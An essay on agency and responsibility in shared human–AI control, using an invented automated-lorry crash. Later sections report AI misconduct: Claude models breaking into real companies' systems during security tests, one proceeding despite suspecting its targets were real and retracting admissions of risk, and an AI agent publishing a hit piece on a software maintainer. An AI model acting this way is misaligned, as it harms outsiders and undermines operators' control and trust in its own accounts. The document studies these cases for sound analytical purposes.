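# Agency and accountability when humans and AI systems share operational control

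## What action, control and responsibility mean here

Many AI systems now do work such as steering vehicles, buying goods, screening job applicants or prescribing medicine while a person watches, approves or stands ready to step in. When something goes wrong, people ask whose action it was and who has to answer for it. Philosophers of action have long studied the first question, mostly without machines in mind. Moral philosophers, lawyers and engineers have each developed a different vocabulary for the second. "Agent", "control" and "responsible" all have several meanings, so two people can disagree about who was responsible for an accident even when they agree on all the facts.

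The following case is invented. Ana works for a haulage company. She sits at the wheel of a lorry that steers and brakes by itself, and the company requires her to watch the road and take over if the system fails. On a motorway, at 80 kilometres an hour, the system misreads a stationary car ahead and does not slow down. It sounds a warning two seconds before impact. Traffic fills the next lane, so Ana cannot swerve. The lorry hits the car and kills its driver.

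At that speed the lorry covers about 44 metres in two seconds. If Ana needs one second to get her foot onto the brake, 22 metres remain, but the lorry needs about 41 metres to stop if it slows by 6 metres per second every second. She would still hit the car at roughly 54 kilometres an hour, which we assume is fast enough to kill. The warning therefore comes too late for her to prevent the death. A person who had been looking ahead might have seen the car much sooner. The case does not specify what Ana was doing in the minute before the warning, because several verdicts depend on it.

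### Three senses of "agent"

In philosophy, an agent is a being with the capacity to act. Philosophers usually use "agency" more narrowly to mean the performance of intentional actions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* notes. Ana is an agent in this narrower sense.

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, with that person's authority. When Ana signs for a load on the company's behalf, she binds the company. Her power to do this comes from the company's permission, so a driver with the same abilities but no permission would lack it.

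Computer scientists use the word "agent" for software that pursues a goal over many steps. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), by the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton, breaks this sense of agency down into seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, attaching expected values to the available options, choosing among them, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all of this without outside intervention. Each capacity comes in degrees. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room both count as agents at the low end of the scale. Chai and Railton describe most current AI agents as taking their final goal from a human and working out the intermediate steps themselves.

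The lorry's driving system is an agent in the computing sense. It is not an agent in the legal sense, because it has no authority to bind the company, and philosophers disagree about whether any such system could be an agent in the philosophical sense. Because these senses differ, calling the system an "AI agent" does not show that the AI, rather than some person, performed the act of hitting the car.

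### Acting, omitting and letting happen

The standard view of action goes back to the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. On this view, an event is someone's action if it was intentional under some description. Davidson's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* retells, is a man who flips a switch, turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar. He did not know the burglar was there, but alerting the burglar is still something he did, because the same movement was intentional under the description "flipping the switch". Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect, because a description of what someone did can stretch to include the consequences.

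Ana intentionally switched on the driving system that morning, and the crash was a consequence, so "running into the car" describes something she did, though unintentionally. But the accordion effect applies equally to the manager who sent the lorry out and the engineer who released the software, since each intentionally did something that had the crash among its consequences. On the standard view, then, several human actions led to the crash, and there is no reason to single out Ana's.

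Davidson added that an intentional action is one caused by the person's beliefs and desires, but he also found a problem with this claim. Suppose a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the man falls. The climber's desire caused the movement, yet he did not let go intentionally, and arguably did not act at all. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt responded by looking at what happens during the movement instead of before it. He argued that in an action, the person guides the movement as it goes along. A person can do this without doing anything else, as when a driver coasting downhill is content with the car's speed and direction and never touches the controls. In Frankfurt's view, the driver is still guiding the car as long as he is ready to intervene and could do so with some effect.

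That proviso matters for supervisors. By Frankfurt's test, Ana could have been guiding the lorry for hours without moving, as long as she was ready to brake and braking would have worked. In the last two seconds braking would not have worked, so by the same test she was not guiding the lorry then.

Philosophers usually call a failure to act an omission only when the person ought to have acted. If Ana was reading her phone, she omitted to watch the road, because watching it was her job. A passenger reading beside her would not have omitted anything, since the passenger had no duties and no brake pedal. Omissions can also be intentional. If Ana saw the stationary car in good time but decided to leave it to the system, which had braked for such cars before, she intentionally omitted to brake. Her inaction then expressed a decision, much as an action would.

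A person lets something happen only if they could have prevented it. Once the warning sounded, neither Ana nor the passenger could prevent the crash, so neither was letting it happen at that point. But if Ana saw the car earlier, while she could still have prevented the crash, and did nothing, she did let it happen.

Omissions are awkward for Davidson's causal claim. The encyclopedia's entry reports Carolina Sartorio's argument that even an intentional omission is often best explained by an intention the person didn't form, rather than one she did. An inattentive supervisor is a plainer example, because she never thinks of braking and so never decides against it. Theories that look for a mental cause behind each piece of conduct have the fewest candidates to cite in this kind of failure.

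### Control and knowledge

Whether Ana deserves blame is a further question. Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she had enough control over it and was suitably aware of what she was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) presents these conditions as each necessary and together sufficient.

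On one common account, a person controls an action if she could have done otherwise. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), replaced this with responsiveness to reasons: the action must come from the person's own way of deciding, which must be able to recognise good reasons for acting differently and sometimes act on them. She controls an outcome in the world only if it also depends on how she moves her body. Ana's way of deciding is clearly responsive to reasons, since she would brake if she had a good reason to. But after the warning she does not control the outcome, because no movement of hers would prevent the crash.

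The knowledge condition covers several kinds of awareness. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. To be blameworthy, John would plausibly need to be aware of what he was doing (he may have thought the button was a light switch), what made it wrong and what might follow. Some philosophers add that he must be aware of an alternative. Philosophers also disagree about how much he must foresee. Some say he must foresee this specific kind of injury, others say the possibility of harm is enough, and many consider only what he could reasonably have foreseen.

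Ignorance does not always excuse, though. If John threw away the instruction booklet unread, most philosophers would hold his ignorance against him. They would say the same of Ana if she threw away a company manual explaining that the system misreads stationary cars. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that blame for an ignorant act must derive from blame for an earlier act that caused the ignorance, and that the earlier act is blameworthy only if the person knew at the time that it was wrong. Hardly anyone who throws away a manual thinks they are doing wrong, so if the argument works, people are blameworthy for ignorant wrongdoing far less often than is commonly supposed.

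Critics reply with cases of forgetting. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy, although the allergy never crossed her mind. The critics look right about supervisors at least. A supervisor's job is largely to pay attention, and she does not notice a lapse of attention as it happens, so a rule that excuses every unnoticed lapse would excuse nearly every failure at the job. But the critics' reply holds only if she could have avoided the lapse, and how long a person can keep watching a machine that almost never fails is an empirical question.

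The usual view treats control and knowledge as separate conditions for responsibility, but some philosophers, including Alfred Mele and Neil Levy, regard knowledge as a component of control, according to the encyclopedia's notes to the same entry. Ana's case supports their view. Her brakes worked throughout, but she didn't get the information early enough to use them, so she lost control of the outcome. If nobody else meets both conditions either, the crash may be an example of what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

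### Hart's four senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsibility" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety. This is role-responsibility, which covers the duties that come with a position. He got drunk and was responsible for the loss of the ship. This is causal responsibility, which a storm can also have. Doctors judged him responsible for his actions because he had the mental capacities of a normal adult. The courts held him criminally and civilly responsible, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. Hart grouped legal and moral responsibility together as liability-responsibility.

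*Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) describes Hart's idea of capacity as the abilities to understand the considerations that bear on one's action and to direct one's own behaviour. As a trained lorry driver, Ana has both.

Ana's role-responsibility comes from the company's instruction. Hart thought that people reserve the word "responsibilities" for duties that require care or attention over a long period, and watching a road for a whole shift is such a duty. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an assigned duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and free of conflict with their other duties. It gives instant takeover of an automated vehicle as an example of an unrealistic demand. Watching the road may be achievable, but rescuing the situation within two seconds of a warning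 is not. If the company was relying on Ana to do that, she faced a capability gap, because she had the responsibility without the time to fulfil it.

Porter and colleagues take their test for causal responsibility from legal theory. A factor is a cause if it was a necessary element in some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. By this test, Ana's failure to brake after the warning was not a cause, since the speed and the distance already guaranteed a fatal crash. Any earlier inattention on her part was a cause if an attentive driver would have seen the car in time. The software's error and the company's decision to put that software on the road were also causes.

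Liability depends on the law in question. To prove negligence in common-law countries, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. Most crimes require a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness.

A person or company can have one of moral responsibility, accountability and liability without the others. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise. Accountability means having to explain oneself to somebody who can impose consequences. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" differently, to mean deserving blame.) Liability means being legally bound to pay, or open to punishment. Suppose a van hid the stationary car from Ana until the moment of the warning. She has done nothing blameworthy, and a negligence claim against her should fail. She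 is still accountable, because the police and her employer will want to know what she saw and did, and either can act against her if her explanation is poor. The manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product without anyone proving that it was careless. If Ana was instead on her phone, she is blameworthy and probably negligent, and the company may have to pay for her negligence because it employs her, even if nobody else there did anything wrong.

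### Ways of dividing control

The engineer Thomas Sheridan used the term "supervisory control" for arrangements in which a person instructs a computer from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer runs the process through its own sensors and actuators. Sheridan's supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors, intervenes and learns from experience. These tasks can be divided among several people. Ana only monitors and intervenes, while other people chose and configured the system and had the job of learning from its earlier mistakes.

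A person and a machine can divide the work in four main ways. The person may approve each step, as when a doctor signs every prescription that a system drafts. She may monitor the machine and have the power to intervene, as Ana does. The two may take turns, with the lorry driving on the motorway and Ana driving in town. Or the person may only set the goal, such as a destination, and leave the rest to the machine. Engineers and lawyers often say that the human is "in the loop" when the process requires her input and "on the loop" when she supervises and steps in only if necessary. Someone "in command" decides how the system functions overall.

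These labels are a poor guide to how much the person can change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a more precise measure, which counts the points at which a human's answer could alter the machine's output, excluding the option to stop the machine altogether. In the paper's example, if a route planner proposes one route and the driver can only accept or refuse it, the count is zero, and the arrangement is called trivial monitoring. If the planner offers several routes and she picks one, the count is one. If it repeatedly asks about her plans and adjusts to her answers, the count has no fixed limit. Chiodo and colleagues favour this last arrangement because the human can catch mistakes before the final output, though the process becomes harder to predict. By this measure, a doctor who can only sign or reject a draft has no more influence over its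 content than a person with a stop button, however many drafts she reviews.

For road vehicles the usual vocabulary is the scale of driving automation from SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineering. The descriptions in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) come to this:

| Level | What the system does | What the human has to do |
|---|---|---|
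| 0 | No sustained part of the driving | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Supervise continually and intervene when needed |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervise continually and intervene when needed |
| 3 | Drives under defined conditions | Drive after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | Drives under defined conditions | Nothing to keep the risk down while the system drives |
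| 5 | Drives wherever and whenever a human could | Nothing |

Only systems at Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems. Older writing uses the names in SAE's 2021 edition, such as "partial driving automation" for Level 2 and "conditional driving automation" for Level 3.

The SAE levels describe the roles that a system's design assigns, regardless of what people actually do. In SAE's example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. Ana's lorry could therefore be at Level 2 or Level 3, depending on its design. If its makers designed it for continual supervision, it is at Level 2, and she was supposed to be looking for stationary cars the whole time. If they designed it to drive by itself until it raises an alert, it is at Level 3. Inside Autonomous Vehicles reported that, under the 2021 edition, a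 Level 3 user may get at least a few seconds to prepare, so a two-second warning looks like a fault in the system. The company's order to keep watching adds a duty that Ana owes her employer, but it does not change the lorry's level. A statute may also define who is driving differently.

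## Can a machine perform an action of its own?

In an example from Chai and Railton, a man asks an AI agent to buy him a cinema ticket for Friday evening. Without further prompting, the software looks up what is showing, reads reviews, uses what it has learned about his tastes and pays for a ticket. The man does not choose the film himself. Whether choosing it was his act, the software's act or no act at all depends on what counts as an action, and philosophers give at least four answers.

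### Machines as tools

The simplest answer is that software is a tool. If machines have no intentions, and the only purposes involved are those of the people who build and use them, then on the standard view whatever a machine does is either something a person does with it or not an action. The man bought the ticket, much as Davidson's man alerted the burglar. If a bug had made the software buy forty tickets, that would have been a malfunction, like a burst pipe, and not an action.

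This fits a hammer better than a machine that works out its own steps. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, made entirely new moves, and Chai and Railton report that its play improved as its developers removed human input. No person intended any one of those moves, but they weren't accidents either, because they depended on the position and on what was likely to win.

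A defender of the tool view can point out that a homing torpedo also adjusts its course, and nobody credits the torpedo with actions. Carrigan (2023) similarly argues in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI* that ChatGPT is not a free-standing system, because a company directs its improvement. These replies show that the machine's purposes come from people, but steps towards someone else's purpose can still be actions, as they are when an employee pursues her company's goals. The tool view therefore also needs the claim that she has made those goals her own in a way that no machine could.

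### Floridi's agency without intelligence

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, count a system as an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, whether or not it has intentions. An interactive system changes state in response to a stimulus, an autonomous one can change state without a stimulus, and an adaptable one can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features an observer chooses to track. They argue that some software is an agent because it meets the criteria at some chosen level.

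Somebody who tracks only the movements of Ana's lorry sees it brake for cars, change lanes unprompted and, after a few months, leave cyclists more room. At that level the lorry is an agent. An engineer who can also see the software knows that the manufacturer updated it, so the lorry didn't change its own rules. At the engineer's level the lorry isn't adaptable, and so it isn't an agent.

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, argued that large language models handle text extraordinarily well but lack intelligence and understanding. In 2025 he named this agency without intelligence "Artificial Agency" and, as *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) reports, distinguished it from the purposefulness of living things, mechanical determinism and human intention. The Moritz College of Law's lecture summary, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, reports that he advises asking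 what kind of agency AI has instead of debating whether it really thinks.

*From AI to Octopi and Back* objects that an octopus's tentacle also meets the 2004 criteria, yet isn't an agent because nobody can make sense of its behaviour in isolation. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes that the criteria leave out goals, even though people usually design artificial systems to achieve them. If the goals belong to the octopus, this omission may explain why a tentacle meets the criteria without being an agent. Floridi and Sanders could reply that a tentacle is an agent for a biologist who tracks only the tentacle, and that calling it one does no harm. But then whether Ana's lorry acted depends on which level of abstraction someone picks, and after a crash the manufacturer and the victim's family would probably pick different ones.

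### The functionalist case

Functionalists do require goals, but they define a goal by what it does. Their argument runs as follows:

1. What makes a state a representation or a goal is its role in the system, whatever the system consists of.
2. Anything that has representations and goals, and can act on its goals in the light of its representations, is an agent.
3. Some AI systems have such states and can act on them.
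4. So some AI systems are agents in the philosophical sense.

Pauer-Studer (2014) attributes the functionalist account of agency to Christian List and Philip Pettit, who used it to argue that companies and governments are agents. In *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, List (2021) extended the comparison to machines, arguing that AI systems are also non-human, goal-directed and able to affect the social world. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, List and Pettit hold that a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably explain and predict its behaviour by assuming that it does.

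A functionalist can attribute goals to AlphaZero without also attributing them to a thermostat. We can predict a thermostat by assuming that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, but describing its switch predicts it just as well, so talk of wanting adds nothing. Nobody could practically predict AlphaZero's play from its circuits, but anyone can predict that it will try to win.

Wong (2025) raises a different objection, that the literature gives reasons for treating artificial systems as agents but assumes that they can act and doesn't ask how this is possible. The objection is fair against anyone who relies on prediction alone. It is weaker against Chai and Railton, whose list of seven capacities sketches a mechanism in which a system acts on an expectation and revises it if the result is different.

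### What critics find missing

Critics think that a mechanism of this kind could run without anything acting. They argue that acting means doing something for a reason, that a consideration can be a reason only for someone it matters to, and that nothing matters to a machine. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier disagrees with Floridi's view that language models have no intelligence, but she also questions whether they are agents. She wants to call something an agent only if what it does can be "up to" it. It was up to the man whether he went to the cinema. The software could have picked another film, but a critic will say this means only that other inputs would have produced another output.

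A functionalist can say the same of a brain. If the software drops a film because it lasts four hours and the man hates long films, the software has responded to a reason against choosing it. The critic has to explain what more is needed, and one candidate is answerability. Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's reason. Language models readily answer that question, but their answers may have little to do with what produced the behaviour.

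Demanding standards for action may also exclude too much. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a hierarchical view of agency, on which a dog eats when hungry, while a person can ask why she eats under stress and decide to stop. If all action required such reflection, dogs and toddlers would never act. A critic can avoid this result by saying that a dog acts because it has needs of its own, but the argument then depends on whether having needs requires feeling, and functionalists deny that it does.

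### Agents and moral agents

Someone can accept that a machine acts without accepting that it can deserve blame. When a dog bites a child, the dog has done something, but only its owner might deserve blame. A moral agent, in the usual sense, can be morally responsible for what it does. However, as Facal (2026) points out in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, AI researchers often describe agents without assuming robust moral responsibility.

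Floridi and Sanders use "moral agent" more loosely. They set a threshold on something an observer can measure, and call an agent good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. If the threshold for Ana's lorry is a minimum distance from other vehicles, the lorry counted as evil once it hit the car. Such an agent doesn't need free will, mental states or responsibility. "Evil" then means little more than "out of range", but the definition lets us assess a system's conduct without settling what goes on inside it.

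List distinguishes intentional agents from moral agents. He tentatively allows that an AI system, like a company, might be a responsible moral agent under certain conditions. He suggests that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or some arrangement transfers liability to someone else.

Véliz (2021) denies that algorithms can be moral agents. She compares them to zombies, philosophers' imaginary creatures that are physically just like us but experience nothing. In her view, a being must feel to value anything, and must value something to act for moral reasons. For an algorithm, "don't cause pain" is at most a list item with a number for its importance. Companies seem to be a counterexample, because they feel nothing, yet people hold them responsible. Véliz could reply that a company's members do feel and can bring their understanding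 of pain to its decisions. An AI system has no members who could do this.

In a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton focus more on accountability. Authorities can fine a company or break it up even though it has no unified mind, and Chai and Railton think the law could regulate AI agents similarly. For the near future they place responsibility with the producer or the user. But they imagine an autonomous vehicle that has passed every applicable safety standard and causes an accident while its human "co-pilot" is taking due care, so that neither producer nor user seems to be at fault. They suggest penalising the AI agent by limiting its resources or its freedom of action, since it could learn from the setback. One obstacle is identifying the agent, because the program may run partly in the cloud and its developers may keep replacing it. Véliz could accept the whole proposal,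 because a penalty meant to improve future behaviour doesn't have to be deserved.

### The 2026 security-test incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It covers four incidents in which models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had asked each model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information, but didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. They said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no human contribution between steps.

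| Model | What it did | What it wrote about its target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security firm's database | Simulated, apart from brief doubts |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped on recognising a real company | Simulated, until shortly before it stopped |
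| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied and altered the user records of a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outsider's machine after trying and failing to abandon the exercise | Part of the exercise |

On the tool view, the testers intentionally ran a security test and in doing so unintentionally broke into real companies. Floridi and Sanders could set a threshold of zero unauthorised entries, but all four models crossed it, so neither approach distinguishes between them.

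A functionalist can say more, because a break-in can be described in several ways and may be intentional under only some of them. Each model planned its way into a computer to find the secret and changed its plan when something failed, so it intentionally entered that computer. Whether it intentionally entered a real company's computer, or intentionally did so without permission, depends on how it represented the target. Its written reasoning is weak evidence of how it did. After *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared in July, Anthropic withdrew its claim that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. Anthropic had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

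A better test is to change the evidence and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic's researchers edited the incident records and restarted the models from points after the edits. When they added a record showing Opus 4.7 that the target was an established business, the model still acted against it in about 67% of re-runs, compared with 69% without the record. When they instead added a notice forbidding access, the figure fell to about 23%, and in nearly all of those re-runs the model only read information. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the figure to zero. The model's conduct therefore depended on permission, and hardly at all on further proof that the company was real. By the functionalist's test, Opus 4.7 intentionally entered a real company's system but did not intentionally enter it without permission. It was careless about permission, since it almost never considered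 the question in its reasoning. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it conceded every time that it had no permission.

The evidence about Mythos 5 is more troubling. When separate copies of the model saw the outputs from the incident one at a time, they judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly made that judgment at about 1% of its steps. In re-runs, the researchers strengthened the signs that the target was real just before the model committed to its plan. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of re-runs, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. It abandoned its original route every time only when told outright that the system was on the public internet, and in 22% of those re-runs it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

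Mythos 5 did not clearly intend to attack a *real* company, because it gave up that route once there was no doubt that the company was real. But the possibility of real harm did not deter it. We would call that recklessness in a person, and Anthropic uses the same word for what Mythos 5 did.

The research model comes closer to a simple mistake. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica, so it intentionally broke into what it believed was a simulated system. The mistake was not innocent, because a separate copy judged 66% of the same evidence to indicate a real system, while the model's reasoning at the time had put the figure at 31%. The model eventually stopped, but not dependably, since it did so within ten steps in only 5.5% of re-runs from the same point.

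Critics can draw some support from Mythos 5's answers when researchers asked it to explain its behaviour. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when they presented the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it retracted the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Answers that shift like this are poor evidence of an agent's reasons for acting. But people rationalise too, and we don't conclude that they weren't acting. The functionalist account handles the incidents best because it separates cases that the other accounts treat as the same, using experiments that could have come out differently. It supports only the claim that the models acted, and leaves open whether they could deserve blame.

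### Whether a machine's agency excuses anyone

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, see agency as a status that emerges from social interactions, rather than purely a property of an individual. This status can vary with the observer and the legal setting. They also note that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because blame can then shift from the company to an opaque neural network.

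Such a company would be relying on a bad inference. An employer may have to answer for what an employee did, even though the employee is fully an agent. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) raised the harder question of whether a system that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for its behaviour. Even then, the people who released a system that could change in this way could be responsible for releasing it.

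People may still make the inference, and Anthropic's two accounts show how it could happen. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it added that the models had reasoned in a biased way and behaved recklessly, which could look like an attempt to shift the blame. But when Anthropic looked for the source of the behaviour, it found that it had left some exercises out of Mythos 5's training. These exercises reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic had left them out partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and its employees had found the version without them more usable. It now thinks this decision was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour. An explanation that cited only the configuration error or only the model's recklessness would have missed that decision.

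## When a human and a machine act together

Even if Ana's lorry can act, it did not act alone. The company decided where it would go, Ana switched it on and watched the road, and the manufacturer decided how it would drive. Philosophers have at least four ways of describing such an act, which differ on who hit the stationary car.

### Four descriptions of one crash

On the extended-agency view, the machine is part of the human's own means of acting, like a blind person's cane. Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar claim about the mind in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook, and argued that the notebook is part of his memory because he always carries it, can easily consult it and trusts its contents. If the lorry's sensors extend Ana's perception in the same way, then she drove the whole way and hit the car because something like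 her eyesight failed. The crash is her act, though she probably doesn't deserve blame for it.

But Otto can read his notebook, whereas Ana could not look up what the sensors had registered. The view also treats the manufacturer's defect as Ana's disability. Kropp and Renner, who write about automated healthcare, avoid this by treating agency as something that emerges from the interaction of people, organisations and machines. They point out that a robot can act only together with the people who deploy and maintain it. This account includes the manufacturer again, but we need a further principle to determine which participant must answer for the crash.

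When one party delegates a task to another, what the delegate does within that task counts as the delegator's doing. The company delegated the driving to the lorry and the watching to Ana, so the company drove into the car through the lorry, and Ana failed, or was unable, to prevent it. Delegators usually remain responsible for choosing a suitable delegate, giving clear instructions and checking the work, and Ana's company may have done any of these badly. Unlike a human delegate, the lorry cannot turn a task down or explain afterwards what went wrong, so the company keeps the responsibility that a human delegate would have taken on.

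Nyholm (2017) argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that a self-driving car's agency is collaborative. The car pursues goals, follows rules and defers to an authority who can stop it, but it can't discuss its reasons or take responsibility. In these respects it resembles a small child. A child who plays with her toys while a parent watches is acting on her own. But if the parent has told her to rake leaves and checks that she does it properly, the two are acting together, even if the child does most of the work. The car likewise acts together with people, because they choose its destination and supervise it.

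Nyholm uses another example to show who is responsible. An adult and a child rob a bank together. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but we hold the adult responsible because the adult started the robbery, supervises it and is the only responsible agent of the two. Likewise, Nyholm thinks that a person who supervises a car and would take over if necessary is responsible for its driving. If the manufacturer instead monitors the car and updates it to drive as the manufacturer prefers, the manufacturer seems to be mainly responsible. For particular cases, he suggests asking who can stop the car, whose preferences its driving style follows, who is best placed to observe it and who understands how it works. Ana could stop the lorry until shortly before the warning, and she had the best view of the road. But the manufacturer set the lorry's driving style and understood how it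 worked. Nyholm leaves open who is most responsible when one party chooses the goal and another chooses how to reach it.

The group-agency view is that the organisation itself acted. A company can be an agent under List and Pettit's functionalist test, and its beliefs can differ from its members'. Suppose three managers must decide whether to send out a lorry, and the company's policy is to send it only if the software is reliable and the driver has rested. One manager believes both, another believes only that the software is reliable, and the third believes only that the driver has rested. If they vote on the two statements separately, each passes by two votes to one and the lorry goes out, although two managers think it should stay. The result would be the same if a risk-scoring program cast one of the votes.

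On this model, the company hit the car. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that a suitably organised group can bear responsibility beyond that of its members. Ana and the lorry are a poor candidate for such a group because they had no procedure for settling what the pair believed if she saw the car while the lorry registered an empty lane. A company usually has such procedures, but it doesn't become responsible just by agreeing to pay. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects to List's proposal for transferring liability by agreement, arguing that the transfer plausibly fills a gap only if there is an independent reason to hold the group responsible.

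### What acting together requires

Theories of joint action between people require more for acting together than Nyholm does. On Michael Bratman's account, two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it, and intends that they do so partly because of the other's intention and by plans that fit together. All this must be common knowledge between them. If one plans to paint the house red and the other blue, and neither will adjust, they do not share the intention.

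Ana's lorry meets almost none of these conditions. It reacts when she brakes, but it has no representation of her plans and no intention to act with her. An AI agent built on a language model comes closer, since it can describe its user's plan, fit its own steps to that plan and ask when the two conflict. If functionalists are right about what a goal is, such a system might meet many of Bratman's conditions during a task. It falls short when it pursues the user's goal in a way the user would reject, because it is then no longer trying to succeed through the *user's* intentions.

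Margaret Gilbert's condition is harder for a machine to meet. In her view, two people who go for a walk together are jointly committed to it. Neither can cancel the commitment alone, and if one walks off ahead, the other is entitled to rebuke him. Ana can switch the lorry off without its consent and without wronging anyone. If it drives badly, she can complain to the manufacturer, but the lorry itself owed her nothing. More capable software would not change this, because the lorry would still lack the standing to owe or be owed anything.

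In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) defend describing work between humans and AI systems as collaboration. They are responding to Evans, Robbins and Bryson, who argue that machines lack the shared intentions, moral agency and say over objectives that true collaboration requires. In Mukherjee and Chang's example, a user asks an AI for a climate report, and the AI shifts the focus from the costs of cutting emissions to the ethics of adapting to a warmer climate because of recent scholarship it finds. In their view, the human and the AI jointly determine the objectives. But the AI changed the focus without consulting the user, and a human colleague who did that would have acted alone.

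A critic of Nyholm can therefore accept that the lorry follows rules under supervision but deny that it collaborates with anyone. On this view, the people involved are responsible for it as they would be for any instrument they use. Nyholm's main conclusion, that humans are responsible, still holds. He notes that someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device run by a randomising program can be responsible for the harm it does, and nobody would call that device a collaborator.

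### A means the human would have refused

The four models give different answers when a human sets the goal and the machine picks a means she would have rejected. Suppose that on another day Ana tells the lorry to reach a depot by noon. It meets a queue and illegally drives past it along the hard shoulder without checking with Ana, who would have said no.

The extended-agency view works poorly in this case. A cane that pulled its owner into the road would no longer be part of his means of acting, and the lorry's manoeuvre seems no more Ana's than a muscle spasm would be. On this view, the machine therefore stops counting as part of her as soon as it shows some initiative, which is when we most need to know whose act it was.

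Nyholm's account divides the act between Ana, who set the goal, and the manufacturer, which determined the means. It also makes Ana responsible for the manoeuvre if she noticed it and let it continue. If it was over before she could react, she was not really supervising it. On the group model, the answer depends mainly on what the company's procedures allowed. If its dispatching software penalises late arrivals and nobody has prohibited using the hard shoulder, the company may have done something that none of its staff would have approved.

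Delegation works best here, because a delegated task has limits and we can ask whether the delegate exceeded them. People leave most limits unspoken. Nobody tells a human driver to stay off the hard shoulder, because any competent driver knows the rule and knows that her boss expects her to follow it. A delegator who relies on software to infer such limits takes a risk that she would not take with a trained person. In Anthropic's re-runs, for instance, only an explicit prohibition stopped Claude Opus 4.7 every time. If a limit was easy to state and the delegator did not state it, the fact that she would have refused permission if asked does little to excuse her. Ana has a better excuse, because she could reasonably expect the manufacturer to have built in the traffic rules.

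### The attack on a software maintainer

Willison (2026) describes a real case of this kind from February 2026. An account called crabby-rathbun submitted a minor, clearly AI-generated improvement to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it, and the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him by name. The account belonged to "MJ Rathbun", an AI agent whose owner was then unknown.

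Shambaugh investigated the attack in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his site, The Shamblog. Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator had told the AI agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes and blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported comments from maintainers, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, but also not to be an asshole.

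Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the AI agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. He favoured the first possibility partly because the research and writing were done too fast for a person, and because the code, the attack and a later apology all fell within one 59-hour stretch of activity. He could not rule out the second because nobody can verify an anonymous operator's story.

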